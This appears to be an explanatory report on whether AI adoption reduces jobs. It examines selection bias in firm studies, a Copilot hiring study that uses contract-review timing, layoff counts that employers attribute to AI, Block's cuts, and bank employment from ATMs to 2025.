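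Companies' stated aims can also make job losses harder to see. In an S&P Global survey, 64% of respondents named more efficient processes as a goal of their AI projects, while 24% named a smaller headcount. A company can pursue efficiency, stop replacing people who leave, and truthfully say it never set out to cut jobs. Applicants lose out because the vacancies never appear, and they have no way of knowing that AI was involved.

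"Nobody knows" is a fairer answer about the whole US workforce, which Moynihan was discussing, than about a single company. The size of the US workforce depends on companies that don't exist yet and on what people will want to buy decades from now. A chief executive can much more easily say how many people the company plans to hire next year and how many departing employees it intends to replace.

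## Whether AI changes a firm's growth or growing firms buy AI

Firms that later bought the business version of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, grew by 10.5% in the year to September 2022, while GitHub's other customers grew by 5.4%. The business version went on sale in January 2023, so it can't have caused the difference.

In the November 2026 version of *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research used the dates of GitHub's contract reviews to separate Copilot's effect from existing differences between firms that buy it and firms that don't. They found that Copilot reduced hiring of technical staff, mainly junior programmers. Their method accounts for those differences better than the Danish and Ramp studies do, but its estimates are imprecise.

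### How selection can point either way

Raymond and Dillon first made the comparisons researchers usually make. After firms bought Copilot, their technical headcount was 1.8% higher than expected from the trend at other firms, but their technical hiring was 5% lower. When they compared eventual adopters with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release, the adopters' headcount was about 7% higher and their hiring about 10% lower. A researcher could therefore use the same firms to argue either that AI adds jobs or that it reduces hiring.

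Both results can arise even if the AI tool has no effect on staffing, because firms that later adopted AI hired unusually heavily in 2021 and then slowed their hiring. Suppose two firms each start 2021 with 100 programmers and lose 20 a year. The first hires 40 in 2021, 30 in 2022 and 20 a year after that, while the second hires 20 every year. At the start of 2023, the first firm buys an AI tool that doesn't affect its staffing.

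| | Firm that buys the tool | Other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average hires a year, 2021–2022 | 35 | 20 |
| Average hires a year, 2023–2024 | 20 | 20 |
| Average number of programmers, 2021–2022 | 117.5 | 100 |
| Average number of programmers, 2023–2024 | 130 | 100 |

Difference-in-differences would attribute both a 43% fall in hiring and an 11% rise in headcount to the tool. But the first firm's hiring has only returned to normal, and the people it hired during the boom still work there.

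Selection probably also affects an earlier study of Copilot. In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) found that firms with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters among about 26,000 firms, according to Amor's interview *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. In it, Carpanelli says that early adopters tend to have more resources and technical experience, and that this partly explains the extra hiring.

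The increase was larger at firms that used Copilot more widely, which Amor takes as evidence that AI was responsible. But expanding firms need more licences, so selection could produce the same pattern, as in the Ramp study. A test using share prices found no sign that adopters were already doing better financially, which is somewhat reassuring. The study also measured the chance that a firm hired anyone in a given month, which can rise even if the firm hires fewer people over the year.

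### A slump in technical hiring

Studies that compare occupations instead of firms avoid this kind of selection, but in their results an industry slump can look like an effect of AI. Technical hiring at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample began to fall in March 2022, as the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. That was eight months before ChatGPT appeared and ten months before GitHub launched Copilot for businesses.

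Suppose higher interest rates cut the hiring of programmers by 30% and of nurses by 5%, and no employer uses AI. Programmers do work that AI could speed up, so a researcher comparing the two occupations could easily attribute the 25-percentage-point difference to AI.

Comparing industries has a similar problem. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match) between the share of a sector's firms that use AI and the share that use cloud computing. A downturn in digital businesses would therefore look much like an effect of AI. The paper also tested whether occupations that consist mostly of carrying out tasks lost more ground in industries that use more AI, and found no such pattern.

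### Contract reviews as a lottery

GitHub sells companies a platform where programmers store, check and release code. The platform itself is not an AI tool, and all 5,414 firms in the study were using it before Copilot launched for businesses. Copilot works inside a programmer's code editor, where it suggests code and answers questions about existing programs.

At a large company, lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff have to approve a tool like Copilot before programmers can install it. Bringing them together for a single purchase takes effort, but they already meet about once a year to review the company's GitHub contract. Even before Copilot, the share of firms adding licences for GitHub's main platform rose from about 10% to 40% around a review.

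The firms and GitHub had set these review dates before Copilot's launch. Suppose one bank's review falls in February 2023 and a similar bank's in November. Either bank can buy Copilot at any time, but the first bank's lawyers and buyers meet nine months earlier. The review date therefore works like a lottery that leads some firms to adopt sooner, for reasons unrelated to how fast they are growing.

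Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records for December 2022. They compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs, using monthly staff data from Revelio Labs for January 2021 to June 2025. The average firm had about 8,300 employees, and together the firms employed 38% of the US programming workforce.

If review dates were effectively random, firms with early and late reviews should have been similar before Copilot. They mostly were, with similar growth, hiring rates and shares of junior staff, but the firms with early reviews were larger. GitHub's sales staff earn more commission on bigger contracts, so they had approached the biggest customers early in the year, and later reviews stayed close to the original signing dates. Allowing firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends changed the estimates for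 total technical hiring and separations by less than 1 percentage point.

Firms also don't seem to have timed their Copilot purchases in anticipation of a review. About 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it in each of the months before a review, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of Copilot

Twelve months after a review, firms hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month than firms still waiting for one. This understates Copilot's effect because the review did not change most firms' decisions. Some would have bought Copilot by then anyway, and others still had not bought it.

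To estimate the effect on firms that adopted because of the review, the authors divided its effect on hiring by its effect on adoption. They used quarterly data for their main estimate. After four quarters, a review had raised the share of firms with Copilot by 21.5 percentage points and reduced technical hires by 0.073 in natural logarithms, or about 7%:

effect of Copilot = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340

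A change of −0.340 in logarithms is a fall of 29%. The calculation assumes that a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot. If so, about 78 of every 100 firms hire as they would have without a review, and the other 22 or so account for the whole decline.

The average firm made about 55 technical hires a quarter before Copilot. The estimates imply that this fell to about 51 after a review, and to about 39 at a firm that adopted Copilot because of the review. In the monthly data, hiring fell by 7.6% and adoption rose by 19.3 points after a review, which implies that adoption reduced hiring by 34%, a larger effect than in the quarterly data.

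The 95% confidence interval for the 29% fall runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so this estimate alone doesn't establish that Copilot reduced hiring. The monthly comparison of reviewed and waiting firms is stronger evidence of a decline, because chance alone would be unlikely to produce its 7.6% gap. Slides for the July 2026 version of *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* reported a 36% fall, with an interval from 3% to 65%. That was also a monthly estimate, so the comparable figure changed only from 36% to 34% between the two versions.

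Job adverts suggest that firms wanted fewer people and did not simply struggle to find them. Open technical posts fell by about 14% after a review, though this estimate is also uncertain. Firms took no longer than before to fill the posts.

There was no clear change in separations after a review, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount didn't clearly change either, but this is much weaker evidence that jobs are safe. The average firm has 823 technical staff and hires about 18 a month. If it hires 7.6% fewer people for a year, it ends up with 16 fewer technical staff, or 2% of the total. The measured fall was 1.6%, close to that but too small to distinguish from zero.

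Scaling up the technical headcount estimate in the same way as hiring would give a fall of about 8% at firms that adopted AI because of a review, with a margin of error from a fall of more than 20% to a rise of about 10%. The study is therefore compatible with a fall in technical headcount as large as the overall shortfall in Denmark, and with a rise about as large as Ramp's.

### Fewer junior programmers

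The decline in hiring was concentrated among junior staff whose jobs consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch, with the job titles removed, and estimate how much of each job was coding. The share was 47% for software engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

| New hires | Effect of adopting Copilot on quarterly hiring | 95% confidence interval |
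|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The individual estimates are too imprecise to rank these groups with confidence. The pattern is clearer across eight technical roles, where junior hiring fell more in roles with more coding, but experienced hiring did not. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Adoption lowers this share to an estimated 52%.

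Comparing junior and experienced hires at the same firm also removes the effect of anything that changes hiring across the whole firm, such as a large new contract. After a review, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell about 15% further in roles with a lot of coding than in other technical roles. Interest rates or a general budget cut would not easily explain this difference.

Junior programmers often receive well-defined tasks that someone else can check. Experienced engineers also write code, but they coordinate with other teams and decide how the parts of a system fit together. Raymond and Dillon suggest that an AI tool can therefore replace more of a junior's work, or let an experienced engineer do it instead of delegating it.

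Firms hired roughly as many experienced software engineers as before, but their new recruits were more qualified. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new recruits were on average 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. These figures are effects of a review, so the effects of Copilot itself should be larger. The figures are less reliable than the counts of hires, because around half of the online profiles in the data lack the year of the degree.

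### Placebo tests

Firms might cut hiring around their contract reviews whether or not they buy Copilot, for example because the reviews coincide with annual budget meetings. To check for this, Raymond and Dillon ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They treated each review as if it had happened a year earlier, before Copilot went on sale, and repeated the analysis. They found no clear effect on technical hiring or separations.

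This test offers limited reassurance because it covers only the first two quarters after the placebo review, and most of the decline in hiring in the main results came later. After two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower in the placebo test and 5% lower in the real comparison, and chance could account for either figure. The authors argue, plausibly, that a budget cut should show up quickly, but a year of data after the placebo reviews would have made the test stronger.

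The study also looked at accountants, whom 98% of the firms employ. A hiring freeze or the purchase of general office AI tools should affect accountants too, but firms hired no fewer of them after a review. This result and the stable hiring in technical roles with less coding are better evidence that Copilot caused the decline, though a budget cut limited to junior programmers could still produce the same pattern.

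### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring in the sample fell from 55.3 to 39.2 people a quarter. Copilot's share of this fall depends on which firms responded to it:

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm responds like the average firm after a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only the firms that a review led to adopt respond | about 3 | 19% |
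| All adopters respond as strongly as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

The last assumption is doubtful. Firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have wanted it for new projects, and so might have cut hiring less or not at all. Even if the assumption holds, about half of the decline had other causes. A study that attributed all of the decline to AI would overstate Copilot's effect by a factor of two to ten.

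### Limits of the Copilot study

The results cover one tool at large, established companies and end in June 2025, before coding agents were common in large firms. These agents can carry out a whole programming task on their own. Anthropic's Claude Code and its competitor Cursor launched their business versions later that year. Agents can do more of a junior programmer's work than the early Copilot could, but they also make new software cheaper to build. The study can't show which effect is larger now.

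Here too, part of the decline may reflect managers' expectations of AI and prove temporary. The decline could also cause a shortage of experienced engineers in a few years, which would give firms a reason to train juniors again.

Dillon's employer, Microsoft, owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and the adoption data come from GitHub's internal records. It isn't clear which result would suit Microsoft. Buyers may like a tool that saves on recruitment, but GitHub sells licences per user, so fewer programmers could mean fewer sales. Baird and colleagues, who found more hiring, work at GitHub and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft also owns, so ties to Microsoft can't explain why the two studies disagree.

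### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Firms | What counts as adoption | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish study (Bonin and colleagues) | Danish firms of all sizes that first used AI in 2023 | Survey answer | Each firm's departure from its 2021–2022 trend, compared with firms without AI in the same industry | Employment 11% further below trend by late 2025, because of adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff |
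| Ramp study (Kharazian and colleagues) | 5,633 US adopters, many in technology | Payments to AI vendors of at least $100 a month for three months | Firms with similar AI spending that adopted later | Headcount 10% higher at the heaviest-spending third, no clear change at the rest |
| Copilot study (Raymond and Dillon) | 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe | At least one Copilot licence | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | Technical hiring 29% lower at firms that a review led to adopt, no clear change in technical headcount |

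The conflict is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Ramp's figures are averages over the first two years, while the Danish gap grew steadily to 6% after two years and so averaged about 3%. Ramp's estimate for lighter spenders, who make up 70% of its adopters, was −0.6%, with a margin of error that reaches almost −4%. The two studies are therefore compatible for most adopters. They clearly disagree only about Ramp's heavy spenders, whose gain was at least 5% even at the low end of the margin of error.

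Part of the remaining conflict comes from comparing hires with headcount. A firm can hire fewer programmers than before and still employ more people in total, so the Copilot study does not directly contradict Ramp's result. This distinction can't explain why the Ramp and Danish results differ, because both studies measured total employment.

Firm size doesn't explain the different results either. Ramp's heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, and the Danish adopters that fell behind had fewer than 100. All three studies cover 2023, 2024 and at least part of 2025, so the dates probably don't explain it. The Ramp and Copilot studies use the same source of staff data and the same definition of entry-level jobs. Yet the number of entry-level engineers rose by 6% at Ramp's heavy spenders, while large firms that adopted Copilot hired far fewer junior programmers. Differences between countries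 may play some role, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found fewer juniors at American adopters too.

Selection could explain why the two results have opposite signs, since it may bias them in different directions. Ramp's heavy spenders were already growing quickly, which may inflate their gain. The trend projected for Danish adopters from 2021 and 2022 may be too steep, which would exaggerate their shortfall. Firms that later bought Copilot grew about 5 percentage points faster than other firms in the year to September 2022. If Danish adopters had a similar lead and then lost it, they would be about 15% further below trend after three years even if AI had no effect, which is more than the measured gap.

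That calculation shows how sensitive the Danish result is to the trend, but the result could still be right. The Copilot sample consists of large firms, and large Danish adopters stayed on trend. The much bigger shortfall in AI-exposed occupations also suggests that AI played some part. But about half of the Danish adopters said in the survey that AI had not yet been profitable, which would be surprising if it had let most of them manage with far fewer staff.

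What firms use AI for may also matter. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a French study in which adopters had higher employment overall. The link was positive for firms that used AI for computer security and slightly negative for those that used it in administration. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would group them together.

The results could also differ because the firms responded differently to AI. The Copilot estimate applies to large companies that adopted only once a scheduled meeting made it easy, and these may have had few new projects waiting. Ramp's heavy spenders bought AI on their own initiative. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller and younger firms might use cheaper software development to expand and hire more engineers. If so, AI may reduce junior hiring at an established bank and increase it at a software start-up, and the average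 effect across all adopters would depend mostly on how many of each kind of firm a study includes.

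## What layoffs blamed on AI show

US employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, about a fifth of the total and up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These figures depend on what employers choose to say in public, and they leave out many firms that shrink without announcing it. They do seem to avoid the problem of comparing adopters with other firms, because the employer names the cause.

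The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the AI figures from the firm's November report. They are consistent with the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), which put AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to 2025 at 71,825. Adding this year's AI-attributed cuts gives exactly the 214,218 that the firm now reports since 2023.

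### How Challenger counts job cuts

Each month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and stated reason. It does not check the reasons. If an insurer says it is cutting 500 jobs because of AI, Challenger may count all 500 as AI-attributed, even if the insurer lost its biggest client the month before. Some employers give several reasons. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, named AI as one of the reasons for a large cut it announced in November, so only some of those jobs should be attributed to AI.

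The count combines immediate cuts with plans that will take years, and layoffs with jobs eliminated when someone leaves, according to CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges. It also leaves out jobs that a company eliminates a few at a time.

Counts of announced job cuts leave out most layoffs. Employers announced about 63,000 cuts a month in 2026, while official statistics show about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges a month. Announced cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the official figure.

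Hiring freezes aren't included either, so a count like this would have missed nearly all of the shortfall at Danish companies that adopted AI. Goldman Sachs found signs that large American companies were also holding back on hiring. Those that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than others did, Fortune (2025) reported.

Announcements can also exaggerate job losses, because companies don't always carry out their plans. According to Carrier Management (2025), announced cuts in the first ten months of 2025 were 65% higher than a year earlier, but actual layoffs stayed low at least until mid-September, when official data stopped because of a government shutdown. Economists at Goldman Sachs consider new claims for unemployment benefit less noisy and more representative than announcements, though claims may rise later.

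### A handful of large announcements

Layoffs blamed on AI reached a record in May 2026, fell almost to zero by October and then rose more than 16-fold in a month. The figures below for May come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and those for other months come from summaries by Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, CME Group (2026) and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The two-month figures are the differences between successive cumulative totals.

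| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The 97% fall in job cuts blamed on AI between May and October does not reflect an equal fall in AI's ability to replace people. A few big employers can move the total this much, and November's rise was probably due largely to Procter & Gamble. The company plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. If the plan covers around 15,000 jobs and the company spreads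 the cuts evenly to the end of 2030, it will cut about 300 jobs a month.

The 2025 figures were just as erratic. Employers blamed AI for 31,039 cuts in October, more than half of the annual total, and for only 142 in December. A single month's figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether AI is replacing more people than before.

Annual totals are steadier, but they are also hard to interpret. The share of cuts that employers attributed to AI rose from 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same period of 2026, partly because total cuts fell by 41%. Much of that drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92% after the mass reductions in the federal workforce in 2025. Outside government, announced cuts fell by about 23%.

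AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000 over the same period, while all cuts in technology, the main industry citing AI, rose by only 25,000. If technology companies account for most of the rise in AI-attributed cuts, they must have attributed fewer cuts to other causes. The count can't show whether those other pressures eased or the companies started using AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway.

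### Goldman Sachs's three figures

Goldman Sachs reported in December 2026 that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023. Its tally rose by about 72,000 between the end of April and the end of October 2026, and Challenger's rose by 72,266. The two probably rely on much the same announcements, so Goldman's count is hardly independent confirmation of Challenger's.

Goldman's and Challenger's counts have not always agreed. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's highest monthly figure up to April 2026 was about 21,900, so for October 2025 Goldman must have counted at least 9,000 fewer AI layoffs than Challenger did. Deciding which announcements blame AI evidently takes some judgement.

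Goldman also uses a model to estimate AI's net effect on employment, and its June estimate was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains that the model scores each occupation on how easily AI could displace people and how much it could help them, then combines the two scores. In April the bank estimated that AI was removing 25,000 jobs a month where it replaced people and adding 9,000 where it assisted them, a net loss of 16,000.

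Data centres need electricians, builders and cooling specialists. Goldman also estimates that the trades involved have 319,000 more jobs than they would have if they had followed the general trend in construction since 2022.

| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 layoffs | Announced layoffs that companies attribute to AI, without subtracting any hiring | May 2023 to October 2026 |
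| 11,000 jobs a month | Modelled net effect on payroll growth in industries that AI affects | Estimate from June 2026 |
| 319,000 jobs | Construction employment above its normal trend | Since 2022 |

The 208,000 figure leaves out vacancies that companies quietly closed because of AI and jobs that AI helped create outside construction, so subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs.

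The construction jobs can't simply be added to the monthly estimate either, because the June figure may already include some of them. Lichtenberg attributes the estimate's improvement from 16,000 to 11,000 to data-centre building. Goldman's April article said the estimate did not fully capture those jobs. Adding all 319,000 could count some of them twice, and nobody outside the bank can easily tell how many.

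The construction figure is uncertain. It was 212,000 in June and has since grown by about 18,000 a month, twice the pace Goldman reported at the time. Either building accelerated sharply or Goldman revised its estimate of the trend. Lichtenberg points out that this work ends when the buildings are finished.

### Block

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that Block would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees, about 40%. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote to shareholders. Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day, Kurtenbach (2026) reported.

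Dorsey later said on a podcast that Block's leaders arrived at the number by asking how few people they would need to keep the service running, how few to comply with regulators, and how few to meet their promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI (Fortune, 2026). A company that had simply hired too many people would also find a surplus by asking these questions.

Block had been trying to limit its workforce well before the announcement. It set a cap of 12,000 employees in 2023, cut 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, and was planning to cut up to 1,100 more after performance reviews in early 2026, according to Fintool, a financial data company. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that the restructuring began in 2024, as the share price lagged. These earlier cuts support the suspicion that Block was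 overstaffed. AI may still have played a role, because Block was also investing heavily in AI tools and had built its own, called Goose.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, rejected the idea that the cut was "about bloat". Fortune (2026) reported that gross profit per employee rose from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and that Block's targets imply about $2 million for 2026. Most of that last increase would come from having fewer employees, since cutting the workforce from 10,000 to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee from $1 million to $1.67 million even if gross profit doesn't grow. Block would then need gross profit to rise by 20% to reach $2 million. It rose by 24% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

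If Block meets the target, it will have shown that it can grow without the 4,000 people. That would be important evidence on whether companies that adopt AI need fewer staff, but it would not show whether AI took over the work or the work was unnecessary. The growth in profit makes it unlikely that falling sales forced the cut.

By mid-March, Block had rehired at least four of the people it laid off, including one it had dismissed by accident (Miller, 2026, *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions*). That is about one in a thousand, far too few to suggest that the company regretted the layoffs. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, by February 2027, but announced cuts have so far fallen in most industries.

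### Whether AI is an excuse

Deutsche Bank economists call it "AI redundancy washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, according to Foxxe Labs' *Goldman Sachs Data Shows AI Already Erasing 16,000 US Jobs Monthly*. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she sees no sign in the data that AI is replacing workers in large numbers.

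Her observation counts against claims of mass replacement, but it can't show that employers are making excuses. Even if AI caused all of the roughly 13,000 cuts that employers attribute to it each month, they would be hard to see among 1.6 million layoffs. A better test of an individual announcement is whether the company can name the tasks AI has taken over and show that the software now does them.

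Some AI-related layoffs may be missing from the count because employers don't always want to blame AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's October 2025 cuts were meant to strengthen its culture and remove layers of management, and that neither AI nor cost-cutting was the reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*. A company that wants its remaining staff to use AI willingly has good reason not to tell them that their colleagues lost their jobs because of it.

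Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, argues that even where AI isn't replacing the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". For example, a technology company that wants to spend another $500 million a year on data centres could pay for them by dismissing 2,500 people who each cost $200,000. AI would do none of their work, but the company would have kept them if it had not been buying AI. It could truthfully say that AI was the reason for the layoffs, but this would mislead anyone who took it to mean that software could do those jobs. The company might also rehire if it later spent less on AI.

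The explanation that companies cut staff to pay for AI fits those behind the data-centre boom, which are spending enormous sums. It fits ordinary adopters less well, because most of those in Ramp's payment records spent about $3 per employee a month on AI, too little to require layoffs.

### Share prices, morale and productivity

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, found some direct evidence that companies are moving money from payroll to AI. He and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed US companies over five years. Some of the companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up capital, he writes in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Fortune, 2026).

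Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts also became more common over the same period. Ma thinks managers deliberately cut staff to show investors a quick return on AI. That is plausible, but both kinds of announcement would probably have become more common as AI spread, even if the companies investing in AI were not the ones cutting jobs.

If managers blame layoffs on AI to please investors, it usually doesn't work. The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or negligible. Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception. Managers may still expect a reward, particularly after Block's example.

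Ma's team also compared companies' financial results with millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Productivity was strongly linked to employees' attitudes to AI but had no measurable link to managers' optimism about it. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Ma concludes that layoffs make the remaining staff fear for their jobs and resent AI, which cancels out some of the productivity AI would otherwise bring.

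The link between employees' attitudes and productivity could also have other causes. AI tools that work well may both raise a company's productivity and lead its employees to think well of AI. A struggling company may have low productivity, frequent layoffs and unhappy staff without AI contributing to any of them. To test Ma's explanation, researchers would need to track attitudes and output at similar companies before and after some of them, but not others, announced layoffs blamed on AI.

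## What has happened to jobs in banks

Banks have automated office work for half a century, and American regulators collect staff numbers from them every quarter. The industry total includes both the jobs one bank cuts and the jobs a competitor adds, while a single company's announcement covers only its own jobs. The number of US bank jobs fell by almost 4% between early 2023 and September 2025, but about two-thirds of the fall came in the first year, when generative AI was still new.

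### Cash machines and tellers

Cash machines took over the most common tasks of bank tellers, the staff who serve customers at the counter, yet the number of tellers held up for decades. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, traces this to two changes that nearly cancelled out. Between 1988 and 2004, the average branch in an American city went from 20 tellers to 13. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competed for customers by opening more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of urban tellers in 2004 as a share of the number in 1988:

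13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93

Each city branch lost 35% of its tellers, but the total number of tellers in city branches fell only about 7% because banks opened more branches. They would have needed 54% more branches to keep the total unchanged. Nationally, the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

Tellers also became more useful to banks because they spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

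Cheaper branches were only one reason for the expansion. In an interview quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen said banks wanted more branches partly because deregulation had removed old limits on where they could open them. Suppose deregulation alone would have led banks to open 20% more branches, each with 20 tellers. A city with 1,000 branches in 1988 would then have had 24,000 tellers by 2004 without cash machines. With them, it had about 18,600, or 23% fewer. Cash machines could therefore have removed many teller jobs even though the number of tellers stayed nearly stable.

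The balance ended when customers stopped needing branches. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that the United States has just over 340,000 teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, and that adverts for them have dropped by almost two-thirds. (A fall from 600,000 to 340,000 would be 43%, so the two sources must count tellers differently.) Kiernan attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Cash machines had reduced the tellers a branch needed by seven, to 13, and closing a branch eliminates those 13 jobs as well.

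The essayist David Oks concludes from this history that "it is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This goes too far, because cash machines automated tasks and did reduce the number of tellers each branch needed, although the boom in branches hid the effect. But Oks is right that the smartphone was worse for tellers, because it removed the reason to open more branches. AI could affect banks in either way. A tool that helps staff process loan applications resembles the cash machine, while an assistant that deals with customers directly is closer to the smartphone.

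The jobs that replaced tellers' work are harder to get, and they pay less than they once did. Banks now hire "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who advise customers and sell products. Kiernan reports that these roles paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s and now pay about $52,000. Only 4% of tellers move into better-paid occupations such as loan officer. Many of those occupations require a bachelor's degree, which 83% of tellers don't have.

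### American banks since 2023

Employment at US commercial and savings banks fell by nearly 81,000 from its peak of 2.137 million in the first quarter of 2023 to 2.06 million at the end of September 2025, its lowest level since late 2019. These figures come from American Banker's *Bank jobs hit lowest level since prior to pandemic*, which draws on KBRA Financial Intelligence's analysis of regulatory filings.

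The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause. Banks shed about 54,000 of those jobs by the first quarter of 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. They shed about 27,000 over the next 18 months, so annual losses fell by two-thirds, from 54,000 to 18,000, even as AI tools improved and spread. Something else must have caused most of the early losses, though AI may account for some of the later ones.

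High interest rates are one possible cause of the job losses. They squeezed the margin between what banks earn on loans and what they pay for funds, so banks looked for savings. Sean McGovern, who leads KBRA's research unit, cites both rates and AI, but says "you can't really say that it's one thing or another". He doubts that the jobs will return as rates fall, particularly at large banks, which often adopt new technology sooner than small ones.

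Large banks accounted for the decline in bank jobs in the third quarter of 2025. Those with more than $250 billion in assets cut 9,268 full-time jobs, while smaller banks added 1,642. Citigroup (4,900), Wells Fargo (2,640) and BNY (1,040) made almost all of the cuts. All other banks combined, large and small, gained about 1,000 jobs. If AI were steadily reducing the staff that big banks need, the cuts would probably be spread across more of them.

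Wells Fargo shows how much a bank can shrink for reasons other than AI. It employed about 276,000 people in mid-2020 and 211,000 in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of nearly a quarter that began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Charlie Scharf, its chief executive, attributed the fall to efficiency rather than to outsourcing or the sale of businesses. Discussing AI at a conference in December 2025, he said the bank had not reduced its staff but was "getting a lot more done", according to Republic World's *US Bank Executives Say AI Will Boost Productivity, Cut Jobs* (2025). Since the bank had reduced its staff, he presumably meant that AI was not the reason.

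### JPMorgan and Citigroup

JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup both use AI widely, but their headcounts have moved in opposite directions. *AI is reshaping banking—but not causing a jobs wipeout* (Estrada, 2025) reports that JPMorgan gained about 2,000 employees in the year to September 2025, more than a third of them in corporate operations. Citigroup cut more than twice as many jobs in a single quarter as JPMorgan added that year.

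Citigroup was partway through a restructuring that had cut thousands of jobs over several years. It was also using AI to review programmers' code, and in September 2025 it gave 5,000 employees a trial version of an AI agent. Gonzalo Luchetti, then its incoming finance chief, said AI had raised coding productivity by 9%. A gain of that size could explain only a small part of the job cuts unless most of the jobs cut were in programming.

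At JPMorgan, 150,000 people use the bank's own language model every week. Chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors in February 2026, "We have displaced people from AI, and we offer them other jobs" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*). A growing bank has more places to move displaced staff than one that is restructuring, so the same AI tool could lead to transfers at JPMorgan and dismissals at Citigroup.

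Headcount at other big American banks also changed little overall. Bank of America, whose chief executive compared AI with the office computers of the 1960s, had four fewer employees in September 2025 than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs had about 1,800 more despite several rounds of layoffs that year, so counting only its layoffs would have wrongly suggested that it shrank.

### Twenty-five large banks worldwide

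The picture is similar outside the United States. TABInsights, a research firm that covers the financial industry, added up the staff of 25 of the world's largest banks:

| Year | Employees at the 25 banks |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 4.33 million |
| 2021 | 4.22 million |
| 2024 | 4.36 million |
| 2025 | 4.35 million |

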